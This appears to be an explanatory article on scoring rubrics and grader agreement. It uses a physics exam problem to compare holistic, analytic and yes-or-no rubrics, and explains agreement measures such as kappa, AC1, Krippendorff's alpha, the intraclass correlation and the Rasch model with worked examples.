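# Scoring rubrics and agreement between experienced and novice graders

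## What is a scoring rubric, and why do graders disagree?

A scoring rubric is a written guide that names the criteria for judging a piece of work and describes what earns each score. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays and exam answers, clinical examiners use them to score trainees, and researchers use them to grade what AI systems write. None of these tasks has an answer key, so two competent graders can give the same work different marks. Some of the difference may come from experience, if novice graders judge differently from experienced ones. Rubrics are the usual way to try to reduce disagreement. The alternative is unguided judgement, in which graders apply their own standards without written criteria.

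A problem based on a physics exam at the University of Minnesota shows how much two graders can disagree. A stone weighing 18 newtons (N) whirls on a string in a vertical circle with a radius of 65 centimetres. If the stone is released while moving straight up, it must reach 23 metres above the lowest point of the circle. The student has to find the force on the string at that lowest point, which is 1292 N. Solution E, one of the sample solutions that researchers prepared from the exam, reaches this answer in a few lines of equations, with no diagram or explanation.

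Henderson, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2004), in *Grading student problem solutions*, showed Solution E to 30 physics faculty members and asked each to score it out of ten without a rubric. One professor gave it 4, finding nothing clearly wrong but also nothing to show that the student knew what was going on. Marshman, Maries and colleagues (2016), in *From Instructional Goals to Grading Practices*, showed the same solution to 43 new graduate teaching assistants. One of them also noticed that the solution had no explanation and wrote that the student might not really know the method, but gave it 10 because time is short in a quiz.

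Both graders had a case. The speed *v* of the stone at the lowest point follows from *v*² = 2*gh*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is the 23 metres. The string has to carry the stone's weight, *mg*, and also bend its path into a circle of radius *r*, so the force is *mg* + *mv*²/*r* = 18 + (2 × 18 × 23)/0.65, or about 1292 N. A student who understood the problem would write these equations, but so would one who made two cancelling mistakes by measuring the 23 metres from the point of release and then assuming that the stone goes round the circle at constant speed. Another sample, Solution D, sets out its reasoning in enough detail to expose a pair of cancelling mistakes. Every equation in Solution E also appears in Solution D, apart from trivial changes, and a grader can't tell from the page whether the student who wrote E understood the physics or got lucky.

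The scores of 4 and 10 are an extreme pair. Some professors also gave Solution E full marks, and some assistants marked it down. Of the 30 faculty members, 13 scored E above D, 12 scored D above E and 5 scored them equally. Of the 43 assistants, grading as if for a quiz, 28 scored E above D and 10 scored it below. The assistants preferred the bare correct answer more often, but the faculty were almost evenly split, so experience can explain only part of the disagreement.

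### The same answer under four kinds of grading

A grader without guidance must decide which features of an answer matter, how much they matter, and what a 7 looks like. Herridge, Tashiro and Talanquer (2021) recorded 29 chemistry instructors grading real exam answers, and in 41% of cases the instructor awarded points without building an explicit scheme. One instructor, asked why part of an answer had earned two points, said "I don't know" and guessed that they might be generous by temperament.

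With a holistic rubric, the grader reads a description of each level and gives one overall score. Moskal (2000), in *Scoring Rubrics*, prints an example for college report drafts with four levels, from 3 down to 0. A rubric on the same pattern for the stone problem might run:

- **3:** The answer is correct, and the solution names its principles and justifies its steps.
- **2:** The principles are right, but the explanation has gaps or the solution contains a small slip.
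- **1:** Some relevant equations appear, without a workable method.
- **0:** The solution contains no relevant physics.

Solution E has a correct answer, which fits a 3, but less explanation than a 2 seems to allow. The grader has to decide which description fits best overall, and the professor and the assistant could still choose differently. Their scores would probably be closer together than 4 and 10, though partly because the scale has only four scores.

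With an analytic rubric, the grader scores several criteria separately and then combines the scores. The physics education researchers Docktor and Heller built one for problem solving. Its five criteria appear below as Marshman and colleagues describe them. The two points for each criterion and the scores are illustrative.

| Criterion | Points | Solution E |
|---|---|---|
| Organises the information into a useful description | 2 | 0 |
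| Selects the right physical principles | 2 | 2 |
| Applies the principles to this situation | 2 | 0 or 2 |
| Carries out the mathematics | 2 | 2 |
| Communicates an organised line of reasoning | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 4 or 6 |

The ambiguity in Solution E now affects only one criterion, the application of the principles. A grader who assumes that the student measured the 23 metres from the right place gives 2 points, and a grader who credits only what is on the page gives 0. Docktor and Heller tell graders to "consider only what is written", which would make the total 4. The total also depends on the weights. If description and communication carried one point each and the other three criteria shared eight, the generous reading would earn 8 instead of 6. Whoever writes the rubric still has to decide how much an explanation is worth, but makes that decision once for all graders.

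A binary rubric consists of yes-or-no questions, either in a list or in a decision tree, where each answer leads to another question or to a score. For the stone problem the list might be:

1. Is the final answer 1292 N, allowing for rounding? (Yes)
2. Does the solution include a diagram or a list of known quantities? (No)
3. Does it name the principle that gives the speed? (No)
4. Does it state where the 23 metres starts? (No)
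5. Does the force at the lowest point include the stone's weight? (Yes)

The professor and the assistant would very likely give the same five answers, because no question requires them to guess what the student was thinking. But a checklist cannot record that a step is only half justified. For this reason, Moskal treats checklists as a separate tool from rubrics. A checklist is suitable when the grader needs to know whether the work meets a criterion, and descriptive levels are better for judging how far it does.

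### Four sources of disagreement, and what a rubric can do about each

According to Reddy and Andrade's *A review of rubric use in higher education* (2010), every rubric has three parts: criteria, descriptions of quality at each level, and a scoring strategy, which is the rule for turning judgements into a score. The scoring strategy may be holistic or analytic, and ASCD's *What's Wrong and What's Right with Rubrics* adds that the criteria may carry equal or different weights. These parts relate to different kinds of disagreement.

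**Graders notice different things.** Among the chemistry instructors in the study by Herridge and colleagues, 17 consistently looked for reasoning, 5 looked mainly for keywords and definitions, and 7 moved between the two. One faculty member skimmed a question about plastic wrap and then wondered aloud why students kept writing about wrapping a chair, although the question mentioned chairs. A list of criteria can help by directing every grader to the same features, but it works only for features that its author foresaw. *Do assessors pay attention to appropriate features of student work*, from Cambridge Assessment, cites the language-testing researcher Tom Lumley's suggestion that when an answer does not fit the guidance, assessors have to develop their own strategies and may fall back on intuitive impressions. A list also does not stop graders from noticing other things. Rezaei and Lovorn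 (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, found that spelling and grammar swayed graders even when their rubric gave writing mechanics only 10 points out of 100.

**Graders weigh the same things differently.** The professor and the assistant both saw that Solution E explained nothing, but they disagreed about how many points to take off for it. Marshman and colleagues coded which features the assistants mentioned and which ones affected the score. About half of the assistants mentioned things like diagrams, lists of known quantities or a check of the result, but fewer than a fifth graded on them. The same assistants also gave Solution E an average of 8.3 as a quiz answer and 7.1 as homework, although they listed much the same features both times.

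Henderson and colleagues attribute such differences to where a grader places the burden of proof. Some graders deduct points only when they see evidence of an error, while others award points only when they see evidence of understanding. Of the six professors whose interviews they analysed closely, five placed the burden on themselves and one, who gave the 4, placed it on the student.

Fixed weights can settle this if graders accept them. In *The challenges of changing teaching assistants' grading practices*, Marshman, Sayer and colleagues (2021) gave new physics assistants a rubric that rewarded a well-explained solution process, and had them discuss its benefits during a 15-week course. Many assistants applied the rubric consistently to similar solutions but still did not require evidence of understanding. The activities were not enough to change how they graded. This was a case study of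 one course, and the assistants' own schooling and their departments' habits worked against the change, but it suggests that graders may use a rubric's point scheme without adopting the values behind it.

**Graders draw the line between scores in different places.** Three of the six professors required students to show their reasoning. All three believed that the student who wrote Solution E understood the physics and took off a little for the missing explanation, but their scores were 9.2, 9 and 7. A grader who consistently sets these lines higher is severe, and one who consistently sets them lower is lenient. In *Exposía* (2026), a study of academic writing assessment, one group of graders scored about 0.3 points lower on average than another on one criterion, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores such as 1 and 2. The study distinguishes this pattern from cases in which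 the rubric was ambiguous. Differences in severity can go unnoticed because a severe and a lenient grader may rank the students almost identically. Earlier research cited in *What a difference two years make* (2026), a study of AI-assisted scoring of a handwritten physics exam, found graders who gave systematically different amounts of partial credit even though their scores correlated strongly.

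A rubric addresses this through its level descriptions, and their wording matters. Moskal recommends describing the work ("contain no errors") over judging it ("are good"), since each grader has their own idea of good. Even a careful description leaves borderline cases. In Hasan and Jones's *Assessing the assessors* (2024), an inexperienced dental examiner complained that the model answer offered little guidance on what a pass would be. A description alone may not settle how large a gap in an explanation lowers a score from 3 to 2. Sample answers with agreed scores, and discussion among graders, can help.

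**Graders are inconsistent with themselves.** Hasan and Jones had nine examiners at a UK dental school re-mark essays they had marked nine weeks earlier. Only one examiner's marks stayed in the same grade category, and some moved by two categories. The examiners had a marking guide for the question and a general scheme describing each grade. Interviews recorded while they marked suggest one reason is that all nine ranked the essays against each other, so a mark depended partly on which essay came before. No part of a rubric directly addresses this problem. A fixed text gives the grader the same standard to return to, and yes-or-no questions leave less room for drift, but neither helps a grader who is comparing each essay with the last. Nine examiners at one school are too few to show how common shifts of this size are.

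Some disagreement comes from the question or the field rather than the graders. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI models, lists ambiguous instructions, borderline answers, individual bias, badly designed questions and genuine uncertainty within a field as causes. The disagreement over Solution E came partly from a badly designed question. If the exam question had required an explanation, the solution's author would have had to show the reasoning, and the professor and the assistant would have had less to disagree about.

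### What "experienced" means

Researchers call a grader experienced for at least three reasons: knowledge of the subject, years of teaching, and practice in rating this kind of work. A grader can have one without the others. The assistants who graded Solution E were physics graduate students who knew the subject well but had barely begun to teach. Their knowledge may have made them generous, because a reader who finds the missing steps obvious can fill them in without noticing that the student left them out. Many physics graduate students find introductory problems obvious, and Marshman and colleagues cite a survey in which about 30% said that solving them takes only a "plug and chug" strategy, meaning putting numbers into formulas.

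The faculty members had taught for between 2 and 43 years, but years of teaching are a poor guide to rating experience. Henderson and colleagues point out that teaching assistants do most of the grading at large research universities, so a professor there may have marked fewer scripts in recent years than a third-year doctoral assistant. Rating experience does not provide subject knowledge either. Someone who has scored thousands of essays for a language test may not know whether *v*² = 2*gh* belongs in the stone problem.

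At the dental school, Hasan and Jones found that years of examining did not predict how much an examiner's marks changed on the second reading. Their study can't show whether training matters, because only one of the nine examiners had been trained in examining, and it offers little evidence about subject knowledge, because all nine were dental academics. The trained examiner had been examining for one year, and the examiner with 34 years of experience had neither training in examining nor a postgraduate qualification in education.

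The groups in a single study can also overlap. In the study by Herridge and colleagues, the graduate instructors had taught for one to five years and the faculty members for two to more than ten. Herridge and colleagues found that a readiness to infer understanding beyond what a student had written was related to the grades given by experienced instructors, but not to those given by novices. Because they compared chemistry teachers with different amounts of teaching experience, their finding gives no reason to expect the same contrast between trained and untrained essay raters, who may have taught for equally long.

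### Agreement, consistency and validity

Agreement means that different graders give Solution E the same score, and coefficients such as kappa measure how much they agree beyond chance. Consistency over time means that one grader gives Solution E the same score weeks later. Validity means that the score reflects the quality the exam is supposed to measure, which here might be getting the right force or being able to explain it. A rubric could improve any one of these without changing the others. If every grader had followed the assistant and given Solution E a 10, agreement would be perfect, but the score would still be a poor measure of whether the student could explain the physics.

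## How is agreement between graders measured?

In example A, a novice and an experienced grader score the same six answers out of ten. The novice gives 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the experienced grader gives 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. They put the answers in the same order, with the same gaps between them, but never give the same score. Exact agreement is therefore zero, while quadratic weighted kappa is 0.85 and the correlation is 1. Studies of rubrics use all of these measures, but many report only one. To judge whether a rubric improved agreement between two graders, a reader needs to know which differences each measure detects.

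### Exact and adjacent agreement

Exact agreement is the share of pieces to which both graders give the same score. Adjacent agreement is the share on which their scores differ by one point, and researchers often add the two together. In example A, exact agreement is 0% and the combined figure is 100%.

Exact agreement and agreement within one point are both easy to understand, but chance inflates them. Two people choosing scores at random would match half the time on a yes-or-no item, a third of the time on a 0–2 scale and about 1% of the time on a 0–100 scale. On a 0–4 scale, they would score within one point of each other 52% of the time. Agreement within one point is even less informative when graders use only part of the scale. If every score is a 3 or a 4, it is always 100%.

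Ross and LeGrand (2017), in *Assessing Writing Constructs*, analysed 1,315 student writing portfolios at the University of Pennsylvania. The student's own instructor and an outside reader each scored every portfolio on several traits from 0 to 4. On every trait, the two scores were within one point of each other more than 90% of the time, which met the usual standard, but exact agreement fell short of the 70% that researchers treat as ideal. Most portfolios earned a 3 or a 4, which left little room for the two readers to differ by more than a point.

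### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed exact agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For each possible score, the share of pieces to which the first grader gives it is multiplied by the share to which the second grader gives it, and *p*ₑ is the sum of these products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as expected by chance, and a negative value means less. In example A, each grader gives every score from 3 to 7 once across six answers, so *p*ₑ is 5 × (1/6 × 1/6), or 0.14, and kappa is −0.16.

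Kappa can be low despite high exact agreement when nearly all the work earns the same score. In example B, two graders each pass 95 of 100 outputs and agree on 90, all of them passes. Exact agreement is 0.90. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 for passes plus 0.05 × 0.05 for fails, or 0.905, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), about −0.05. If each grader had instead passed 50 outputs and they had agreed on 45 passes and 45 fails, exact agreement would still be 0.90, but chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.80.

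Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and Ross and LeGrand suspected that it explained the very low kappas in their portfolio data. If both graders give every piece the same score, they agree perfectly, but chance agreement is 1, so the formula divides by zero and kappa is undefined.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient called AC1 to avoid the paradox. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term:

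*p*ₑ = [1/(*q* − 1)] × Σ π(1 − π)

In this formula, *q* is the number of possible scores, π is the share of all ratings that received a given score, and the sum runs over the scores. For a pass-or-fail item, the term is 2π(1 − π), which can never exceed 0.5 and shrinks as one result becomes dominant. In example B it is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095), or about 0.89.

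Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, favour AC1 for data like these. But AC1 can be high even when graders never agree on a failure. In example B, ten outputs were failed, each by only one of the two graders. If the purpose of grading was to find the bad outputs, these graders did not agree at all, and kappa reflects that better. Two graders who each failed 5% of outputs at random, without reading them, would on average have an AC1 of about 0.90. When most outputs get the same score, a study needs to report the counts behind the coefficient.

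### Large and small disagreements

Kappa and AC1 treat a 7 against an 8 as no better than a 0 against a 10. Weighted versions correct this by penalising a disagreement according to its size. For scores *i* and *j* on a scale from 0 to *N*, the quadratic weight is

*w* = (*i* − *j*)² / *N*²

and quadratic weighted kappa is

κ_w = 1 − (average weight observed) / (average weight expected by chance)

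Quadratic weighted kappa squares the difference between two scores, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. *N*² cancels from the numerator and denominator, so the calculation needs only the squared differences. In example A every squared difference is 1. Pairing each of the novice's scores with each of the experienced grader's scores, regardless of which answer they belong to, gives an average squared difference of 6.83. Kappa is therefore 1 − 1/6.83, about 0.85.

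Weighted kappa depends heavily on the choice of weights. Some researchers use linear weights, under which a two-point gap counts only twice as much as a one-point gap. The same twelve scores then give a kappa of 0.53. If a report mentions only "weighted kappa", readers can't tell which weights were used. Quadratic weights barely penalize small gaps, so graders who rarely give the same score can still have a high quadratic kappa.

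AC2 is the weighted version of AC1. *ragR* (2026), which describes a software package for evaluating AI systems, gives both formulas. With quadratic weights, AC2 for example A is 0.96. *A Multimodal Dataset of Student Oral Presentations with Sensors and Evaluation Data* (2026) uses AC2 for rubric scores of student presentations because scores on several rubric items were highly skewed. AC2 between teachers' scores and students' self-scores was 0.55.

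### More than two graders

With three graders, a researcher can report a kappa for each of the three pairs or use Fleiss' kappa to get a single figure. For each piece, Fleiss' kappa takes the share of pairs of graders who gave the same score, so a piece with two passes and a fail counts as one third. The average over all pieces is the observed agreement. To estimate chance agreement, it pools all the graders' scores, squares the share of each score and adds up the squares. Cohen's kappa uses each grader's own distribution of scores for this estimate, so the two coefficients can differ slightly even for two graders.

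Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the scores, so on graded scales it treats small disagreements as severely as large ones. *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (Beckman, Burke and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study in which graders scored short statistics answers 0, 1 or 2. Fleiss' kappa for three graders was 0.70, while quadratic weighted kappa for pairs ranged from 0.79 to 0.83. Researchers can add quadratic weights to Fleiss' kappa, as *TripleGrader* (2026), a web platform for grading by teams, does for its 0–10 scale.

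Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between scores for the same piece, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between any two scores in the whole set. The researcher chooses a measure of disagreement that suits the scale. With squared differences, alpha in example A is 0.86, close to the quadratic kappa of 0.85.

Alpha also works when some ratings are missing, which is common when graders divide up a large number of scripts. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, simulated ratings and deleted half of them at random. Alpha stayed within 1% of its true value. Fleiss' kappa, which can use only the pieces that every grader scored, was about 25% too low.

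Alpha's main weakness for comparing novice and experienced graders is that it does not separate a steady difference in severity from random error. Suppose the second grader in example A had alternated between scoring one point lower and one point higher than the novice. The two graders would be equally severe and differ only by random error, and alpha would be 0.88. If a study reports only alpha, readers cannot tell whether its graders need to adjust their standards or read more carefully.

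### Correlation and differences in points

Pearson's correlation is the covariance of two graders' scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It measures how close the points lie to a straight line when one grader's scores are plotted against the other's. Any rising straight line gives 1, so differences in severity don't affect the correlation, which is 1 in example A. Differences in spread don't affect it either. If another grader had given the six answers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the correlation with the experienced grader's scores would also be 1, although the best answer would get 10 from that grader and 7 from the experienced one.

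The Bland–Altman method reports agreement in points. For each piece of work, the researcher plots the difference between the two scores against their average. The mean difference shows how much more severe one grader is than the other. The limits of agreement are the mean difference plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences, and about 95% of differences should fall between them if they follow a normal distribution. The limits are further apart when the differences are less consistent. In example A every difference is 1, so both limits are 1. If the novice had scored the answers −1, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 points above the experienced grader, the mean difference would still be 1, but the limits would be about −1.8 and 3.8.

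Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, give an example in which one rater scored higher than the other at the low end of the scale and lower at the high end. The pattern was clear in a Bland–Altman plot but hard to see in a scatterplot, and the rank correlation was still 0.94. They recommend the Bland–Altman plot only for describing the data, since statisticians have questioned the assumptions behind it. The plot suits continuous scores from two graders. On a 0–2 rubric, most of the points would overlap.

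### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the pieces of work. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat each score as the sum of the overall average, the quality of the piece, the severity of the grader, and noise. In the four versions of the ICC that follow, *W*, *S* and *N* are the variances due to the work, severity and noise, and *k* is the number of graders whose scores are averaged.

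| | One grader | Average of *k* graders |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute agreement | *W* / (*W* + *S* + *N*), written ICC(2,1) or ICC(A,1) | *W* / (*W* + (*S* + *N*)/*k*), written ICC(2,k) or ICC(A,k) |
| Consistency | *W* / (*W* + *N*), written ICC(3,1) or ICC(C,1) | *W* / (*W* + *N*/*k*), written ICC(3,k) or ICC(C,k) |

Researchers estimate the three variances with an analysis of variance, which gives mean squares for the work, the graders and the remaining error. *N* is the error mean square. *W* is the work mean square minus the error mean square, divided by the number of graders. *S* is the grader mean square minus the error mean square, divided by the number of pieces. In example A the mean squares are 7 for the work, 3 for the graders and 0 for error, so *W* is 3.5, *S* is 0.5 and *N* is 0. The consistency ICC is 3.5/3.5, or 1. The absolute-agreement ICC is 3.5/4, or 0.875, for a single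 grader, written ICC(2,1), and 0.93 for the average of the two graders.

Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating both the consistency ICC and the absolute-agreement ICC for a single grader. If the two are nearly equal, differences in severity between graders hardly matter. If the consistency ICC is clearly higher, some graders are harsher than others, and a statistical test on the mean squares can confirm this. The comparison is useful in studies of experience because a consistency ICC alone can't show whether a rubric closed a gap in severity between novice and experienced graders. That coefficient is the same whether the gap is one point or five.

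Consistency is still a stricter test than correlation. The grader who gave 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 has a correlation of 1 with the experienced grader but a consistency ICC of 0.80, because the gap between the two graders' scores changes from answer to answer.

The ICC for the average of many graders can be much higher than the ICC for one grader. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, 265 people rated the completeness of six items. The absolute-agreement ICC for one rater was 0.51, and the consistency ICC for the average of all 265 was 1.00. The study's mean squares give a consistency ICC of 0.57 for one rater, so nearly all of the increase comes from averaging and only a small part from ignoring differences in severity. If one teacher will mark each essay, the ICC for one grader is the relevant one.

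Differences in graders' severity and averaging across graders can both make one agreement coefficient higher than another, and the two effects are easy to confuse. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), reviewers rated competing systems on seven criteria. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.443, while ICC(3,k) for the same ratings was 0.888. The study attributes the difference to some reviewers being consistently harsher or more lenient than others. Severity may well have contributed, but ICC(3,k) also measures the reliability of the reviewers' average rating rather than a single reviewer's. Averaging the ratings of ten equally severe reviewers would raise a single-reviewer coefficient of 0.443 to 0.888.

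Every ICC also depends on how much the work varies in quality. Suppose the experienced grader had scored six answers 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5, and the novice had again given each one a point more. The graders would disagree by as much as in example A, but ICC(2,1) would drop from 0.875 to 0.375, and quadratic weighted kappa from 0.85 to 0.33. A rubric tested on a wide mix of essays can therefore appear to work better than the same rubric tested on a class of similar students.

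The versions in the table also assume that the same graders score every piece. The researchers who collected the student presentations rejected the ICC because different classmates had rated different presentations. Geijer and colleagues suggest a simpler one-way model for such designs, but Liljequist and colleagues show that it gives misleading results when graders differ in severity. Geijer and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an ICC needs at least 30 varied pieces and three graders. Example A falls far below that and only illustrates the arithmetic.

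### Severity as a measurement

The many-facet Rasch model estimates each grader's severity directly, along with the quality of each piece and the difficulty of each criterion. It describes the odds that a piece will get a particular score instead of the one below:

ln(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

*P*ₖ is the probability of score *k* and *P*ₖ₋₁ the probability of the score below it. θ is the quality of the work, δ the difficulty of the criterion, α the severity of the grader and τₖ the difficulty of getting from score *k* − 1 to score *k*. All four are measured in logits, which are natural logarithms of odds. If one grader is one logit more severe than another, that grader's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores are lower by a factor of about 2.7.

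*Analyzing rater severity in a freshman composition course* applied the model to three instructors at a private university in Kuwait, all with around 20 years in the profession. Each used the same rubric to mark the midterm essays of their own students, 109 in all. All three also marked the same six essays, so that the model could put them on one scale even though their students were different. The study used overall scores, so its equation had no term for criteria.

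The instructors' severities were −0.53, 0.24 and 0.29 logits. The most lenient instructor was 0.82 logits below the most severe, and so had about 2.3 times the odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores. In marks, the lenient instructor gave about 2.5 points out of 100 more than either colleague for work of the same quality. This difference was statistically significant, while the other two instructors did not differ measurably from each other. The size of the gap depends heavily on the six shared essays, which is a small number for linking three classes.

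A separation index uses such estimates to calculate how many distinct levels of severity a group has. One common version is (4*G* + 1)/3, where *G* is the true spread of the severities divided by their average measurement error. For the three instructors the index was 6.76, which would mean almost seven levels of severity among three people. The study concluded that this figure was not readily interpretable and suggested that it resulted from the large number of essays per instructor. More essays reduce the measurement error, so *G* rises even if the differences between instructors stay the same. A high index shows that graders differ in severity, but the size of the differences in logits or marks is needed to judge whether they matter.

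The model also produces fit statistics, which compare a grader's actual scores with the ones the model predicts. The expected value is 1, and a much lower value means that the scores vary less than predicted. One instructor had a value of 0.39, below the study's limit of 0.5. All three instructors gave scores between 70 and 80 far more often than any others, and 70 was the mark needed to pass. A severity estimate alone would not have revealed this clustering.

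The basic model gives each grader a single severity for all work and all criteria. A grader who is harsh on grammar and generous on argument can appear average unless the researcher adds a term for the combination of grader and criterion. Severity is also relative, because the software sets the graders' average severity to zero. The model cannot detect that the whole group is too generous without a reference score from outside the group.

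### Graders are only one source of error

A student who solves the stone problem may fail a problem about a pendulum, so even if two graders agreed perfectly on both solutions, the student's total would depend on which problem the exam included. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed, extends the logic of the ICC to several sources of error. Researchers have several graders score several tasks by each student, then split the variance in the scores among students, graders, tasks and their combinations. The shares of variance below are invented for illustration.

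| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Some students are better overall | 50% |
| Some graders are more severe | 5% |
| Some graders favour particular students' work | 5% |
| Some tasks are harder | 5% |
| Some students do better on particular tasks | 25% |
| Everything else | 10% |

The reliability of a student's average score is the students' share divided by itself plus the error that remains after averaging. More graders reduce the shares that involve graders, and more tasks reduce the shares that involve tasks:

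reliability = 0.50 / [0.50 + 0.10/*g* + 0.30/*t* + 0.10/(*g* × *t*)]

where *g* is the number of graders and *t* the number of tasks. With one grader and one task, reliability is 0.50. A second grader raises it to 0.56, and a second task raises it to 0.63 without any extra graders. In this example even a rubric that removed all the differences between graders, and the 10% of everything else, would only raise reliability to 0.63. Published shares vary from one exam to the next, so a researcher has to estimate them for the exam in question. The method also needs a design in which several graders mark several tasks, and many rubric experiments have only one task.

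### What the length of the scale does to a coefficient

The scores in Example A can be converted to shorter scales without changing anyone's judgement. On the 0–2 scale in the table below, scores of 0–3 become 0, scores of 4–6 become 1 and scores of 7–10 become 2. The pass mark on the pass-or-fail scale is 5.

| Scale | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa | Quadratic weighted kappa | ICC(2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
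| 0–10 | 0% | −0.16 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 0–2 | 67% | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Pass or fail | 83% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Exact agreement and Cohen's (unweighted) kappa rise as the scale gets shorter, because a one-point difference disappears when both scores fall in the same band. Quadratic weighted kappa and the ICC fall, because the shorter scale discards evidence that the graders ranked the answers in the same order. These directions can vary with the data and with where the boundaries lie, but *Inter-Rater Reliability of Collateral Status Assessment Based on CT Angiography*, a study of how doctors read brain scans, also warns that unweighted kappa tends to be lower on scales with more grades.

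Experiments on rubrics can be misleading if the rubric also changes the number of possible scores. Suppose graders first mark essays out of 100 by unguided judgement, and then mark them with a four-level rubric. Exact agreement will almost certainly rise, even if the rubric's descriptions have no effect, because there are fewer scores to choose from. A checklist of yes-or-no questions inflates exact agreement even more. If the experiment reports quadratic weighted kappa instead, the shorter scale may hide a real improvement. The comparison is fair only if both groups use the same scale, for example if the unguided group uses the rubric's scale without its criteria and descriptions.

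Converting the scores afterwards is a weaker remedy. Researchers sometimes divide the average gap between two scores by the length of the scale to compare scales of different lengths. In example A, the average gap is 10% of the 0–10 scale but 17% of the 0–2 scale, because the graders' scores for two answers fall on either side of a boundary and so differ by half the 0–2 scale.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, in separate sessions about a week or more apart. The items came from six collections and included pairs of sentences to compare for meaning, summaries of news articles and answers to general questions. The absolute-agreement ICC for the panel of twelve was 0.957 on the 0–5 scale, 0.941 on the 0–10 scale and 0.953 on the 0–100 scale.

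The three values look almost identical, partly because they describe the average of twelve people. Working backwards through the formula for averages gives about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for a single grader, which differ more noticeably. The ranking of the scales also changed with the task. For summaries, the panel's ICC was highest on the 0–100 scale, at 0.963 against 0.930 on the 0–5 scale. For judging whether answers were true, it was highest on the 0–5 scale, at 0.881 against 0.826. Each task had only 25 items, so some of this variation may be chance.

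Li and colleagues let graders give fractional scores, such as 3.7 on the 0–5 scale. Their experiment therefore isolated the effect of the scale's endpoints from the effect of having only a few scores to choose from. Most rubrics allow only whole levels, so the conversion in example A is closer to what happens when a school replaces percentages with a rubric.

### Verbal labels

Many studies describe a coefficient in words, but the cutoffs vary. In 1977 the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed calling a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, they acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide. The brain-scan study uses a scheme from the statistician Joseph Fleiss in which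 anything from 0.40 to 0.75 is "fair to good", so a kappa of 0.65 is "substantial" under one scheme and "fair to good" under the other. Ross and LeGrand cite a scheme for writing portfolios in which a reliability of 0.48 between readers counts as high.

The label can also depend on which coefficient is used. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* examined how well pairs of clinicians agreed on diagnoses of personality disorders. One pair's diagnoses gave a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). Geijer and colleagues consider the kappa labels inappropriate for AC1. They also warn against comparing kappas across studies except in broad terms, because the mix of scores affects kappa so much.

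Agreement coefficients from small samples are also uncertain. A kappa of 0.65 from 50 essays might have been 0.55 or 0.75 with 50 others. Zapf and colleagues recommend estimating this uncertainty with a bootstrap. A computer draws 50 essays at random from the original 50, allowing repeats and keeping all the graders' scores for each essay together, and recalculates the coefficient. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the confidence interval. By their reasoning, a study can claim "substantial" agreement only if the lower end of the interval is above 0.6. They also found that the standard confidence interval for Fleiss' kappa misses the true value too often.

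A more useful benchmark is how consistently a single grader scores the same answers. In the statistics study that Beckman and colleagues describe, an experienced grader used the same rubric to rescore answers he had marked about seven years earlier, and the quadratic weighted kappa between his two sets of scores was 0.88. Pairs of different graders had reached 0.79 to 0.83 on the same kind of answers, so a better rubric or more training could have brought them only a little closer.

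## How much does a rubric raise agreement over unguided judgement?

How much a rubric can raise agreement depends on how far apart graders are without one. In 1912 the psychologist Daniel Starch and the education professor Edward Elliott had 142 English teachers, each from a different high school, mark the same two examination papers out of 100. One paper's marks ran from 64 to 98 and the other's from 50 to 98. In their follow-up studies soon after, more than 110 mathematics teachers gave one geometry paper marks from 28 to 92, and 70 history teachers gave one history paper marks from 43 to 90.

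In a review of research on marking reliability, Meadows and Billington note that Starch and Elliott had expected teachers to agree more when marking mathematics than English. Starch and Elliott thought that some mathematics teachers had marked the geometry paper down for its poor appearance while others had overlooked this, and that teachers' standards might vary with the level of their schools.

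The range of marks exaggerates the usual disagreement between graders, because it depends only on the highest and lowest marks and never narrows as more graders are added. The ranking of subjects by disagreement also depends on the measure. *What We Know About Grading* lists the history paper as the one that divided teachers most, although the geometry marks had the widest range.

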